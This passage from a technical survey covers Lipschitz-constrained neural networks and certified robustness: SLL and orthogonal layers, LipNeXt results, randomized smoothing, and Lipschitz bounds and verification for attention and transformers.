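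Sherry and colleagues instead let the weights grow and divide a layer's step into several shorter ones when necessary to stay within the limit. For example, if the total step is 1 and ‖A‖² reaches 5, the layer takes three steps of size 1/3. The network therefore gets deeper during training, although the number of weights stays the same.

### SLL layers give each neuron its own step size

The convex potential layer uses one step size for all neurons, which is limited by the largest singular value of the weight matrix A. Suppose A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), b is zero and σ is ReLU. Then ‖A‖² = 9. In the first coordinate, the layer reflects positive values from x to −x. In the second, it multiplies positive values by 7/9. This shrinkage is unnecessary, because the two neurons act on separate coordinates and each could make a full reflection without violating the Lipschitz bound.

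Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, remove this restriction. They replace ‖A‖² with a diagonal matrix T that has one positive entry per neuron:

x_new = x − 2AᵀT⁻¹σ(Ax + b)

The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − AAᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The proof is the same as before, except that we divide the inequality for neuron i by T_i before adding the inequalities together. The squared gap then changes by at most −4vᵀT⁻¹v + 4vᵀT⁻¹AAᵀT⁻¹v. The condition on T makes this bound at most zero.

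Checking eigenvalues during training would be slow, so Araujo and colleagues use a formula that always satisfies the condition:

T_i = Σ_j |a_i · a_j| q_j/q_i

The q_i are positive numbers that the network learns along with its weights. They let the network lengthen one neuron's step by shortening the steps of neurons that overlap with it. In the two-neuron example the rows do not overlap, so T has entries 9 and 1, and both neurons reflect fully. Araujo and colleagues call these SDP-based Lipschitz layers, or SLL, because the condition on T has the form of a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of convex optimisation problem.

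They also show that the linear map AᵀT^(−1/2)x is 1-Lipschitz under the same condition. Several earlier constructions therefore differ only in their choice of T and in whether they use the linear or the residual form:

| Entries of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to ‖A‖² | Spectral normalisation | Convex potential layer |
| All equal to 1, with AAᵀ = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2Aᵀσ(Ax + b) |
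| Sums of absolute inner products | Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SLL with all q_i equal |

The original accuracy figures for SLL are unreliable, and an October 2023 erratum attributes them to an implementation error. For the largest network on CIFAR-10, the SLL paper's main table gives a certified robust accuracy of 65.8% at radius 36/255 and 51.3% at 108/255, while *LipNeXt* lists 64.8% and 47.1%.

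### Orthogonal layers

A 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink differences as well as preserve them, and unnecessary shrinkage weakens the certificate. If ten layers each multiplied the difference between two classes by 7/9, only 8% of it would remain. The margin would shrink in proportion, but the certificate would still be calculated with L = 1. Meunier and colleagues suggest that this may be why their networks resisted attacks much better than rival networks but did not have a similar lead in certified accuracy.

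An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so multiplying the layer constants gives exactly 1 with no slack. Meunier and colleagues connect orthogonal layers to the same differential equation as their own. They consider a flow with velocity −∇F(x) + Sx, where F is convex and S is antisymmetric. The first part leads to the convex potential layer. The second part is a rotation, which explicit Euler steps expand, as an earlier section showed. The midpoint rule avoids this by using the average of the old and new states:

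x_new = x + S(x + x_new)/2

Solving for x_new gives (I − S/2)⁻¹(I + S/2)x. The matrix multiplying x is called the Cayley transform, and it is always orthogonal. For the rotation at one radian per unit of time, a step of size 1 turns the state by 0.93 radians instead of 1 but leaves its length unchanged. A layer can also use the exact solution, e^S x, since e^S is orthogonal too. Both options add computation, because the Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse and convolutional layers based on e^S need 6 to 12 convolutions to approximate the exponential.

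The activation function also matters, because ReLU discards differences between negative entries. Orthogonal networks often use MinMax instead, which sorts pairs of entries and preserves length. According to Brau and colleagues, a stack of ReLU layers with norm constraints cannot represent the absolute value without weakening the gradient. A residual layer can do so, since the fold above is −|x|.

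### Estimating the bound after training

Instead of building in the bound, one can train a network freely and estimate its Lipschitz constant afterwards. The product of the layer norms is cheap but often loose. For example, the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

has Lipschitz constant 1. As a network, it has two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product gives 2. The product ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active at the same time.

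LipSDP, the method of *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), uses more of this information. It writes down an inequality for each neuron, which for ReLU is the one from the proof above, and searches for the weighted combination that gives the smallest bound. In the example, let u be the change in the input and v₁ and v₂ the changes in the two neurons. The inequalities are v₁² ≤ v₁u and v₂² ≤ −v₂u. Adding them with equal weights and writing d = v₁ − v₂ gives

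(v₁ + v₂)² ≤ 2ud − d² = u² − (u − d)² ≤ u²

The output therefore changes by at most |u|, and the bound is exactly 1. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) likewise describes LipSDP as more accurate than the product of norms, but LipSDP's optimisation problem is difficult to solve for a large network. SLL avoids this because its formula for T is already a solution.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) compares other methods. CLEVER estimates the local constant from gradients at sampled points. It scales well and is often close to the true value, but its estimate is not a guaranteed bound. SeqLip and Fast-Lip use more of the network's structure than the product does, but each suits only certain types of network. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, for two norms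 other than the 2-norm, and needs much more computation. Bound propagation, the method behind the CROWN program that *FI-ODE* used, must be rerun for each new input.

Araujo and colleagues compared running times on the validation set of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With four GPUs, a method that computes local bounds took 41 minutes, while their largest SLL network took 8 seconds.

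A tighter estimate also can't help if the network really is fragile, like the conventional 56-layer network described earlier.

### How LipNeXt trains orthogonal matrices

Most orthogonal layers compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson) avoids this by starting with an orthogonal matrix X and updating it by multiplication:

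X_new = X e^Δ

The matrix Δ comes from the gradient and is antisymmetric, so e^Δ is orthogonal, and so is the product. Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large models use small learning rates, which makes Δ small. If the square root of the sum of Δ's squared entries is below 0.05, the method approximates e^Δ by I + Δ + Δ²/2, which stretches lengths by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. For larger updates, it uses more terms of the series.

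These errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of them shift by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and the inverse matrix mixes them back. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters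 of the entries. Without the shifts, certified accuracy fell to 53.6%.

These blocks have no residual addition. Shifts and orthogonal matrices preserve distances, and absolute values preserve small differences as long as no entry changes sign, so the Lipschitz bound is nearly tight up to the final pooling step.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Apart from the *FI-ODE* row, the figures come from *LipNeXt*.

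| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FI-ODE* | not listed | 78.3 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Convex potential, largest | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

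LipNeXt is several years newer than *FI-ODE*, so the convex potential network, which like *FI-ODE* dates from 2021–22, is a fairer comparison. The convex potential network has nearly the same clean accuracy as *FI-ODE*, but its certified accuracy is 22 points higher. Its size does not explain the gap, because even the smallest version reached 62.3% certified accuracy, with 75.6% clean accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the looseness of *FI-ODE*'s proof, discussed in the previous section.

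LipNeXt beats the convex potential network by 6.8 points at 36/255, even at about a quarter of the size. Training methods have also improved, however, so this gap does not show how much its layers contribute. *LipNeXt* reports results for seven other ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, all trained with generated images, and they range only from 76.4% to 78.3% at 36/255. One of them, SLL, reached 76.8%, 12 points above its earlier result, which came from a network almost three times as large. With the same kind of data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 79.2%. Better data and training therefore seem to matter more than the choice among these layers.

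Making the network larger does not help at every radius. Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt was better than the smaller one at 36/255 but worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse result to overfitting on a small dataset, which the generated images reduce. AOL was best at 108/255 despite its low clean accuracy.

### ImageNet and the cost in accuracy

For two classes, a Lipschitz constraint does not in principle make a network inaccurate, despite a common objection, because it does not exclude any decision boundary. For any boundary, the score can be the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz and, as Brau and colleagues explain, gives the largest certificate possible.

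Murari and colleagues show that wide and deep enough networks with layers of the convex potential type can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region, including such a score. In this first theorem, the initial linear map has no norm limit, so the network's formula alone does not guarantee the Lipschitz bound. A second theorem covers networks of fixed width with norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers, which make the bound automatic. Neither theorem shows that training will find the right weights.

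Individual layers can expand distances if others contract them enough to compensate. Celledoni and colleagues classified points in a plane with ten-layer networks that were 1-Lipschitz overall. With only contractive layers, the median accuracy was 97.3% and the median total flow time was 19.8. Alternating these with layers that could expand distances raised the accuracy to 98% and reduced the flow time to 1.8.

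On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained it twice, once for each test radius:

| Test radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Both networks are 1-Lipschitz and have the same architecture, but clean accuracy is 16 points lower for the one trained for the larger radius. The Lipschitz constraint is the same for both, so the difference comes mainly from requiring larger margins.

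LipNeXt is still less accurate than ordinary networks, even at the smaller radius. Without generated data, it reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and 57.0% on ImageNet, compared with 95.5% and 75.1% for the residual networks of Sander and colleagues described in an earlier section. Generated data narrows the CIFAR-10 gap to about 3 points.

Larger networks have raised certified accuracy, but slowly. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again to 4,096 raised it to 30.0%. Each doubling quadruples the number of parameters, so at this rate, reaching 50% would take five or six more doublings, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many parameters. Adding layers stopped helping, with certified accuracy at 26.9% for 64 layers and 26.8% for 128.

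On the full dataset at 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter model scores 3.6 points higher than BRONet, an earlier convolutional network with 86 million parameters. But BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7%, only half a point less than LipNeXt, which was trained without them. More real data would probably also help. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%, but at that rate each further gain requires twice as much data as the last.

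The certified radii are also small. At the common ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values. A disturbance of length 1 can change 65,025 of them by one brightness step each, so making the whole image one step brighter exceeds a radius of 1. The prediction would probably stay the same after this change, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. This makes training fast enough that an epoch with 1 billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. But Brau and colleagues warn that low precision makes the Lipschitz bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. LipNeXt's layers have ρ = 1 in the bounded-drift recursion, so rounding errors can add up.

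### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier without changing its layers. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and predicts the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, the certified radius is

(s/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

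Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz argument. Averaging over the noise smooths the classifier, making Φ⁻¹ of each class probability (1/s)-Lipschitz whatever the original network.

The method estimates the unknown probabilities by sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to 3.2s. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit to 3.8s. *LipNeXt* reports that the method usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, with a chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. A Lipschitz network needs one run, and its certificate has no sampling error.

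In randomized smoothing, more noise raises the limit on the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. The main results in *LipNeXt* compare its model only with other Lipschitz networks, so they do not show whether Lipschitz networks or smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at radius 1. Smoothing has a clear advantage when the architecture has no useful Lipschitz bound, as with standard attention.

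## Lipschitz bounds for attention and transformers

The certified image networks of the previous section use layers that cannot stretch distances. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention can stretch distances by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax step of attention at least halves differences between score vectors. In tests on attention scores, the largest measured factors were close to this limit, at 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. The scores themselves make attention hard to bound, because each is the dot product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other.

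Three tokens are enough to show this. Let each token be a single number, with values x, R and −R, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The first token's output is

f(x) = (x e^{x²} + R e^{xR} − R e^{−xR}) / (e^{x²} + e^{xR} + e^{−xR})

At x = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The derivative there is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10, and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to 57.5.

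*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. The attention Jacobian contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which has no upper limit if the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart. The proof covers multi-head attention and every p-norm, and the result still holds when bias terms are added to the queries and keys.

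The output is extremely sensitive only at some inputs. In the example with R = 100, a first token at x = 1 puts almost all its attention weight on the token at 100, so small changes to x have practically no effect. Near x = 0, neither of the two distant tokens dominates the attention weights, so a small change to x can shift weight from one to the other and change the output sharply.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

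Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if every token vector has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for one attention head and n tokens it is at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^{1/2}

Here V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices so that the score of two tokens x and y has the form xᵀAy. For fixed R, the bound grows like √n. With a causal mask, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

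They also give a mean-field bound, which treats the tokens as a probability distribution and so doesn't depend on their number:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^{2‖A‖R²}

This bound is better for very long sequences of small tokens, but it grows exponentially with R². The table compares the two bounds for ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1 without a mask.

| R | Length bound, n = 1,000 | Length bound, n = 100,000 | Mean-field bound |
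|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 1,225 | 30 |
| 2 | 442 | 4,416 | 38,800 |
| 3 | 987 | 9,870 | 1.8 billion |

In trained models, the exponent is much larger than in the table. For real text in BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimate that a lower bound on ‖A‖R² is on the order of 100 to 1,000. The mean-field bound is then at least around 10^86, so the length bound is the useful one.

The factor √n is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose all n tokens put nearly all their attention weight on the same token. If that token moves by ε, every output moves by about ε, and the combined change has length about ε√n. The factor partly reflects the choice of norm, though. If we measure only the largest change in any one token, averaging with fixed weights cannot enlarge a disturbance.

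Castin and colleagues also measured the local constant on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT it grew roughly like n^{1/4}, more slowly than the worst-case √n, though it did grow like √n on inputs constructed to be sensitive. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n. The theorem assumes a fixed R, but the size of the tokens after normalisation appeared to change with the length of the text, so the faster growth doesn't contradict the theorem.

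### What normalisation repairs and what it breaks

Normalisation provides the limit on R that these bounds need. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each token vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a normalised vector with d entries has length √d before any learned rescaling. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. In both cases, the attention layer receives vectors whose maximum length depends only on the weights.

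The resulting constant is finite but can be large. For d = 768, the width of BERT, R is √768, or about 27.7. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, a causal mask and 1,000 tokens, the bound for a single head is about 42,000.

Normalisation also magnifies changes to small vectors, because it divides each vector by its size. If the root mean square is 0.001, the division enlarges some changes a thousandfold. Brau and colleagues note that the gain of LayerNorm diverges as the variance of a token's entries goes to zero. Normalisation bounds the input of attention, but without further precautions it has no finite Lipschitz constant itself.

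Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root, which limits the gain to 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. *ROAD* (2026) uses this limit to bound the sensitivity of a stack of transformer blocks. Each block's contribution starts with a scale of one over the number of blocks, which keeps the initial bound independent of depth. But the scales are trainable, so the bound can grow during training.

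A limit of 316 per normalisation is of little use in an ordinary deep model. A 24-layer transformer has 48 normalised sublayers, so even if everything else in each sublayer had Lipschitz constant 1, the residual product bound would be 317^48, or about 10^120.

The actual gain is usually far below the limit, since it is high only for small vectors. It falls as the residual stream grows, to about 0.01 at a root mean square of 100, so a disturbance of fixed size has less effect on the next sublayer when the stream is large. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes this inverse relation for models that repeat one block. A worst-case bound cannot use this relation without a proof that the stream never becomes small.

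### Attention layers designed to be Lipschitz

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance. The weight of token j for query i is proportional to

exp(−‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖² / √(D/H))

where D is the size of a token vector and H the number of heads. The layer is Lipschitz if the query and key matrices are equal. Each token's own key then lies at distance zero from its query, so distant tokens receive exponentially small weights by comparison. In the three-token example, the tokens at R and −R have weights proportional to e^{−R²}. The variance that caused the trouble is then about 2R²e^{−R²} for large R, which goes to zero.

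Distant tokens can still matter if there are many of them. If n − 1 tokens lie at distance R, their combined weight is (n − 1)e^{−R²}, which becomes negligible only once R² is well above log n. This is why the bounds contain a logarithm. They grow like log n for the largest change in any single entry and like √n log n for the 2-norm. Going from 100 tokens to 100,000 roughly triples the first bound.

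Kim and colleagues tested the layer on character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate. The table shows the test loss. For the last row, they also divided each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, which makes the layer together with its residual connection invertible.

| Attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
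| Squared distance, equal queries and keys | 1.168 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Squared distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The constraint reduces performance substantially in shallow models but only a little in deep ones. Dot-product models of more than 10 layers failed to train in this setting, whereas both alternatives trained with up to 18. With a carefully tuned learning rate, however, the ordinary transformer slightly outperformed the version with equal queries and keys.

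*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the dot product but applies it to vectors of unit length, which gives the cosine of the angle between query and key. A scale factor then fixes the range of the scores, so large token vectors can't produce large scores. LipsFormer also replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which centres the vector, to avoid dividing by a small variance. It weights each residual contribution and starts training from matrices with controlled singular values.

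LipsFormer is designed for stable training and does not constrain the weights after initialisation, so its Lipschitz bound can grow as the model trains. Computing a cosine also requires dividing by a vector's length, which again needs a positive ε. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets ε to zero in this step, which may rule out any finite bound.

### A transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query

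Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extend the convex potential layer of the previous section to attention. Their layer changes a query x in the context of tokens y_1, …, y_n by

x_new = x − η Σ_j p_j A y_j

where the weights p_j are the softmax of the scores x · Ay_j. The same matrix A serves for the scores and the values, and the layer subtracts the average where ordinary attention adds it. These two choices make the update a gradient step on the function

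log( (1/n) Σ_j e^{x · Ay_j} )

This function is convex in x. Its second-derivative matrix is the covariance of the vectors Ay_j under the attention weights, the same kind of variance that makes ordinary attention so sensitive. If every Ay_j has length at most B, the gradient is B²-Lipschitz. By the step-size rule for convex functions, the layer is then 1-Lipschitz in x for every η up to 2/B².

For example, if the context has three tokens at 0, R and −R, and A = 1, the variance at x = 0 is 2R²/3. With the largest allowed step, η = 2/R², the derivative of the layer at that point is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 for every R, because the step shrinks at the same rate as the variance grows.

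The constant of 1 applies only to changes in the query while the context stays fixed. For changes in the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that a finite constant C exists that depends on the depth and on the bounded region containing the tokens. They measure the change in context by the average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into the other. Moving one of 1,000 tokens by a distance of 1 therefore changes the context by at most 0.001.

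In self-attention, each token is both a query and part of the context, so both bounds apply. If one of n tokens moves by ε, its own output changes by at most ε(1 + C/n), and every other output changes by at most εC/n. The theorem doesn't show that C is small, so it would be misleading to call the model 1-Lipschitz without specifying that this holds with respect to the query.

The guarantee also requires a known region containing each layer's inputs, because the allowed step size depends on that region. Furuya and colleagues show that, within such a region, these transformers can approximate any scalar function that obeys the same two kinds of Lipschitz limits, however many tokens there are. Like the similar theorem for residual networks, this result does not show that training finds suitable weights.

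Image models can also leave out attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon et al., 2025) certifies a vision transformer that instead mixes positions by shifting parts of the representation, as LipNeXt also does.

### Training a language model under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a bound in force throughout the training of a language model with 145 million parameters. They removed layer normalisation and changed the residual update to

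x_new = (1 − α) x + α · block(x)

with α equal to one over the number of residual connections. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the update, and the bound does not grow with depth. They also divided the attention scores by the length d of the query and key vectors, where the usual divisor is √d. With this scaling, the attention operation is 1-Lipschitz for inputs of unit size.

The bound then depends on the weight matrices. After every training step, a correction keeps the norm of each matrix below a chosen cap. The simplest version, spectral normalisation, rescales the whole matrix. A gentler one, which Newhouse and colleagues call the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value s with t = s − as³, then replaces t with t + at³. With a = 0.1, a singular value of 0.1 hardly changes, 1 becomes 0.973 and 2 becomes 1.37. Since the formula contains only odd powers, a few matrix multiplications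 apply it to all the singular values without computing them.

Guaranteeing a cap on a weight matrix's norm requires a limit on how much each training step can increase it. AdamW doesn't provide one, but Muon, a newer optimiser, produces updates whose norm is at most the learning rate η. The strength a can then be set just large enough to cancel the largest possible increase. Even ordinary weight decay, which multiplies all weights by 1 − λη per step, gives a guarantee with Muon. A matrix of norm 1/λ loses η to the decay and gains at most η from the update, so its norm can't grow further.

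To bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole model, Newhouse and colleagues first bound the size of the activations at each layer, because the constant for attention depends on the size of its inputs. They then combine the constants of the blocks from the first layer to the last. The table below shows results on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation entry observed.

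| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |

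The model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline required four times as many training tokens and a cap of 16, which raised the bound to 10^264. That bound is useless as a certificate, but the caps still had a practical benefit, since the modified architecture diverged during training without them.

The trade-off was mild on a much smaller task. A model with 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, lower than a published baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

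Newhouse's May 2025 thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, gave bounds of 600 and 10^274 for the models at 21% and 39.4%. The July paper lowered them to 10 and 10^264, and the accompanying release of models and data, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (2025), has the same values.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the root-mean-square size of vectors. By this measure, a disturbance of size 0.01 can change the output scores by up to 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that whole change could fall on one score, which would then move by 0.1 × √50,000, or about 22. Certifying the predicted token would require a bound on the differences between individual scores.

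### Why a bound of 10^264 does not show instability

With L = 10^264, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of around 10^−263, which is useless in practice. But L is only an upper bound, and the true constant could still be small. Showing that a model is unstable requires a lower bound on the constant, which can come from a pair of nearby inputs with very different outputs.

The number is so large largely because of how the calculation combines worst cases. In the three-token example, the sensitivity of attention grew with the square of the token size. In a deep model, the attention constants likewise grow with the square of the bound on the activations. Suppose this bound starts at 1 and grows tenfold per layer. The attention constants of 12 layers could then be 1, 100, 10^4 and so on up to 10^22, and their product is 10^132. The exponent of the product grows roughly with the square of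 the depth.

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation entry in the trained model exceeded 160, although the calculation has to allow for values many orders of magnitude larger. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bound may be loose.

Small activations do not prove stability either. The function sin(1,000,000 x) never exceeds 1, but its derivative reaches a million. The baseline, whose activations reach 148,480, has no finite bound in this calculation, but that doesn't show its predictions are fragile. Measuring how strongly a model amplifies typical disturbances requires its Jacobians, which a later section covers.

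### Certifying one input at a time

A local certificate can avoid part of this looseness because it only has to cover the activations possible near one input. The main method is bound propagation, which encloses each layer's possible values between linear functions, as the CROWN program from an earlier section does. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, α,β-CROWN, that supports transformers and won that year's competition. If the first bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately.

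Attention is difficult for this method because it multiplies uncertain quantities. If x is at least a and y is at least b, the product has the linear lower bound

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

The error is (x − a)(y − b), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges. If each number has a range of 0.2, a score that sums 64 such products can be off by 64 × 0.04 = 2.56, or 0.32 after the usual division by √64. Doubling the ranges quadruples the error to 1.28. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so these errors become factors of 1.4 and 3.6.

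Bounds also lose precision when they ignore relations between quantities. Suppose attention averages two values that both equal 5, with weights that could each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights sum to one, so the output is exactly 5, but simple interval arithmetic allows anything from 4 to 6. The next layer starts from this wider range, and the error builds up with depth. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtains tighter intervals than earlier methods, and the advantage grows with network depth.

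It is hard to state one maximum network size for this approach, since a larger network may be certifiable at a smaller radius. The 2024 competition gives an idea of the scale. Tools ran on single cloud machines with at most 24 GB of graphics memory, and had at most six hours for all the instances of a benchmark combined. The transformers in the competition were vision models, far smaller than current language models. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

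The tool Marabou also produced a false proof on the competition's vision transformer benchmark. It could report that no counterexample existed when one did, because an external optimisation program had wrongly declared a problem infeasible. The α,β-CROWN team found the error. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

### What a norm ball means for text

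A small norm ball around an image contains images that look almost the same, but most points in a ball around an embedded sentence correspond to no text. A language model turns each token into a fixed vector, its embedding, so a user can replace one token with another but cannot move an embedding slightly.

Suppose for simplicity that the embeddings of any two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart. A certificate with radius 0.5 around a sentence then covers no other sentence. The certificate is correct, but it gives no protection against an attacker who can only change the text.

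Larger radii have a different problem, which even perfectly tight bounds would not fix. Replacing one token moves a sentence by a distance of 1, and a paraphrase that replaces nine tokens moves it by √9 = 3. A ball that covers the paraphrase needs a radius of at least 3, so it also contains every sentence that differs in a single token. If the original sentence calls a film good, the ball includes the version with "bad" in place of "good". A correct sentiment classifier should change its answer for that version but not for the paraphrase, so it cannot have a certificate of radius 3 here.

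Real embeddings are not equally spaced, and synonyms may lie closer together than unrelated words. But a word and its opposite often occur in similar contexts, so closeness in embedding space does not reliably indicate similar meaning. A paraphrase can also have a different number of tokens, so the distance between the two inputs is undefined without a rule for matching their tokens. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later token to a new position.

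A more meaningful specification lists the allowed changes, for example five synonyms for each of ten words. Counting the original words, this allows 6^10, or about 60 million, sentences. Bound propagation can enclose them all in one region and try to certify them together. The region also contains mixtures of synonym embeddings that don't correspond to any text. If the prediction changes at one of these mixtures, the proof fails even if all 60 million sentences are safe. The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases that are not on the list.

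The 2024 competition included a language benchmark called safeNLP. One of the tools that took part, NeVer2, supports only feed-forward networks with ReLU layers, so the networks it checked were not transformers. Proofs about such networks do not cover any language model that might produce their inputs.

Norm balls are a better match for continuous disturbances, such as rounding errors, noise in an image given to a multimodal model, or a vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream. For instance, Newhouse and colleagues ran the matrix multiplications in their linear layers in an eight-bit number format. This produces small rounding errors in the activations, which a bound on their norm describes directly.

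## Attractors in mathematical models of attention

Attention tends to bring the tokens in an input together, because each token moves towards a weighted average of the others. Over enough layers, all the tokens might end up at the same point. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in simplified models, and these are among the few proofs of attractors in anything like a transformer.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

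Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that interact through attention while depth plays the part of time. Each token x_i is a vector of length 1 and moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i (Σ_j w_ij x_j), with w_ij = e^{β x_i·x_j} / Σ_k e^{β x_i·x_k}

The sum is the attention average. P_i removes its component along x_i, so the token changes direction but keeps its length, as if a normalisation step followed every update. The basic model has one attention head, no MLP and no causal mask. Its query, key and value matrices are all the identity at every depth.

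The number β controls how selective attention is. Physicists call it an inverse temperature, because the weights have the same form as the probabilities of a physical system's states at temperature 1/β. Suppose a token attends to itself (cosine 1), a near neighbour (0.9) and a token at a right angle (0). With β = 0, all three receive weight 1/3. With β = 1 the weights are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and with β = 10 they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003.

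In a transformer, normalised vectors have length √d and their dot products are divided by about √d, so without learned query and key matrices each score would be about √d times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For d = 512, β would be about 23. The learned matrices change this value and make it depend on direction. Castin and colleagues put ‖A‖R², which corresponds to β in the most sensitive direction, at 100 or more in BERT and GPT-2.

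### Four tokens merging

For two tokens at an angle φ, the equation reduces to

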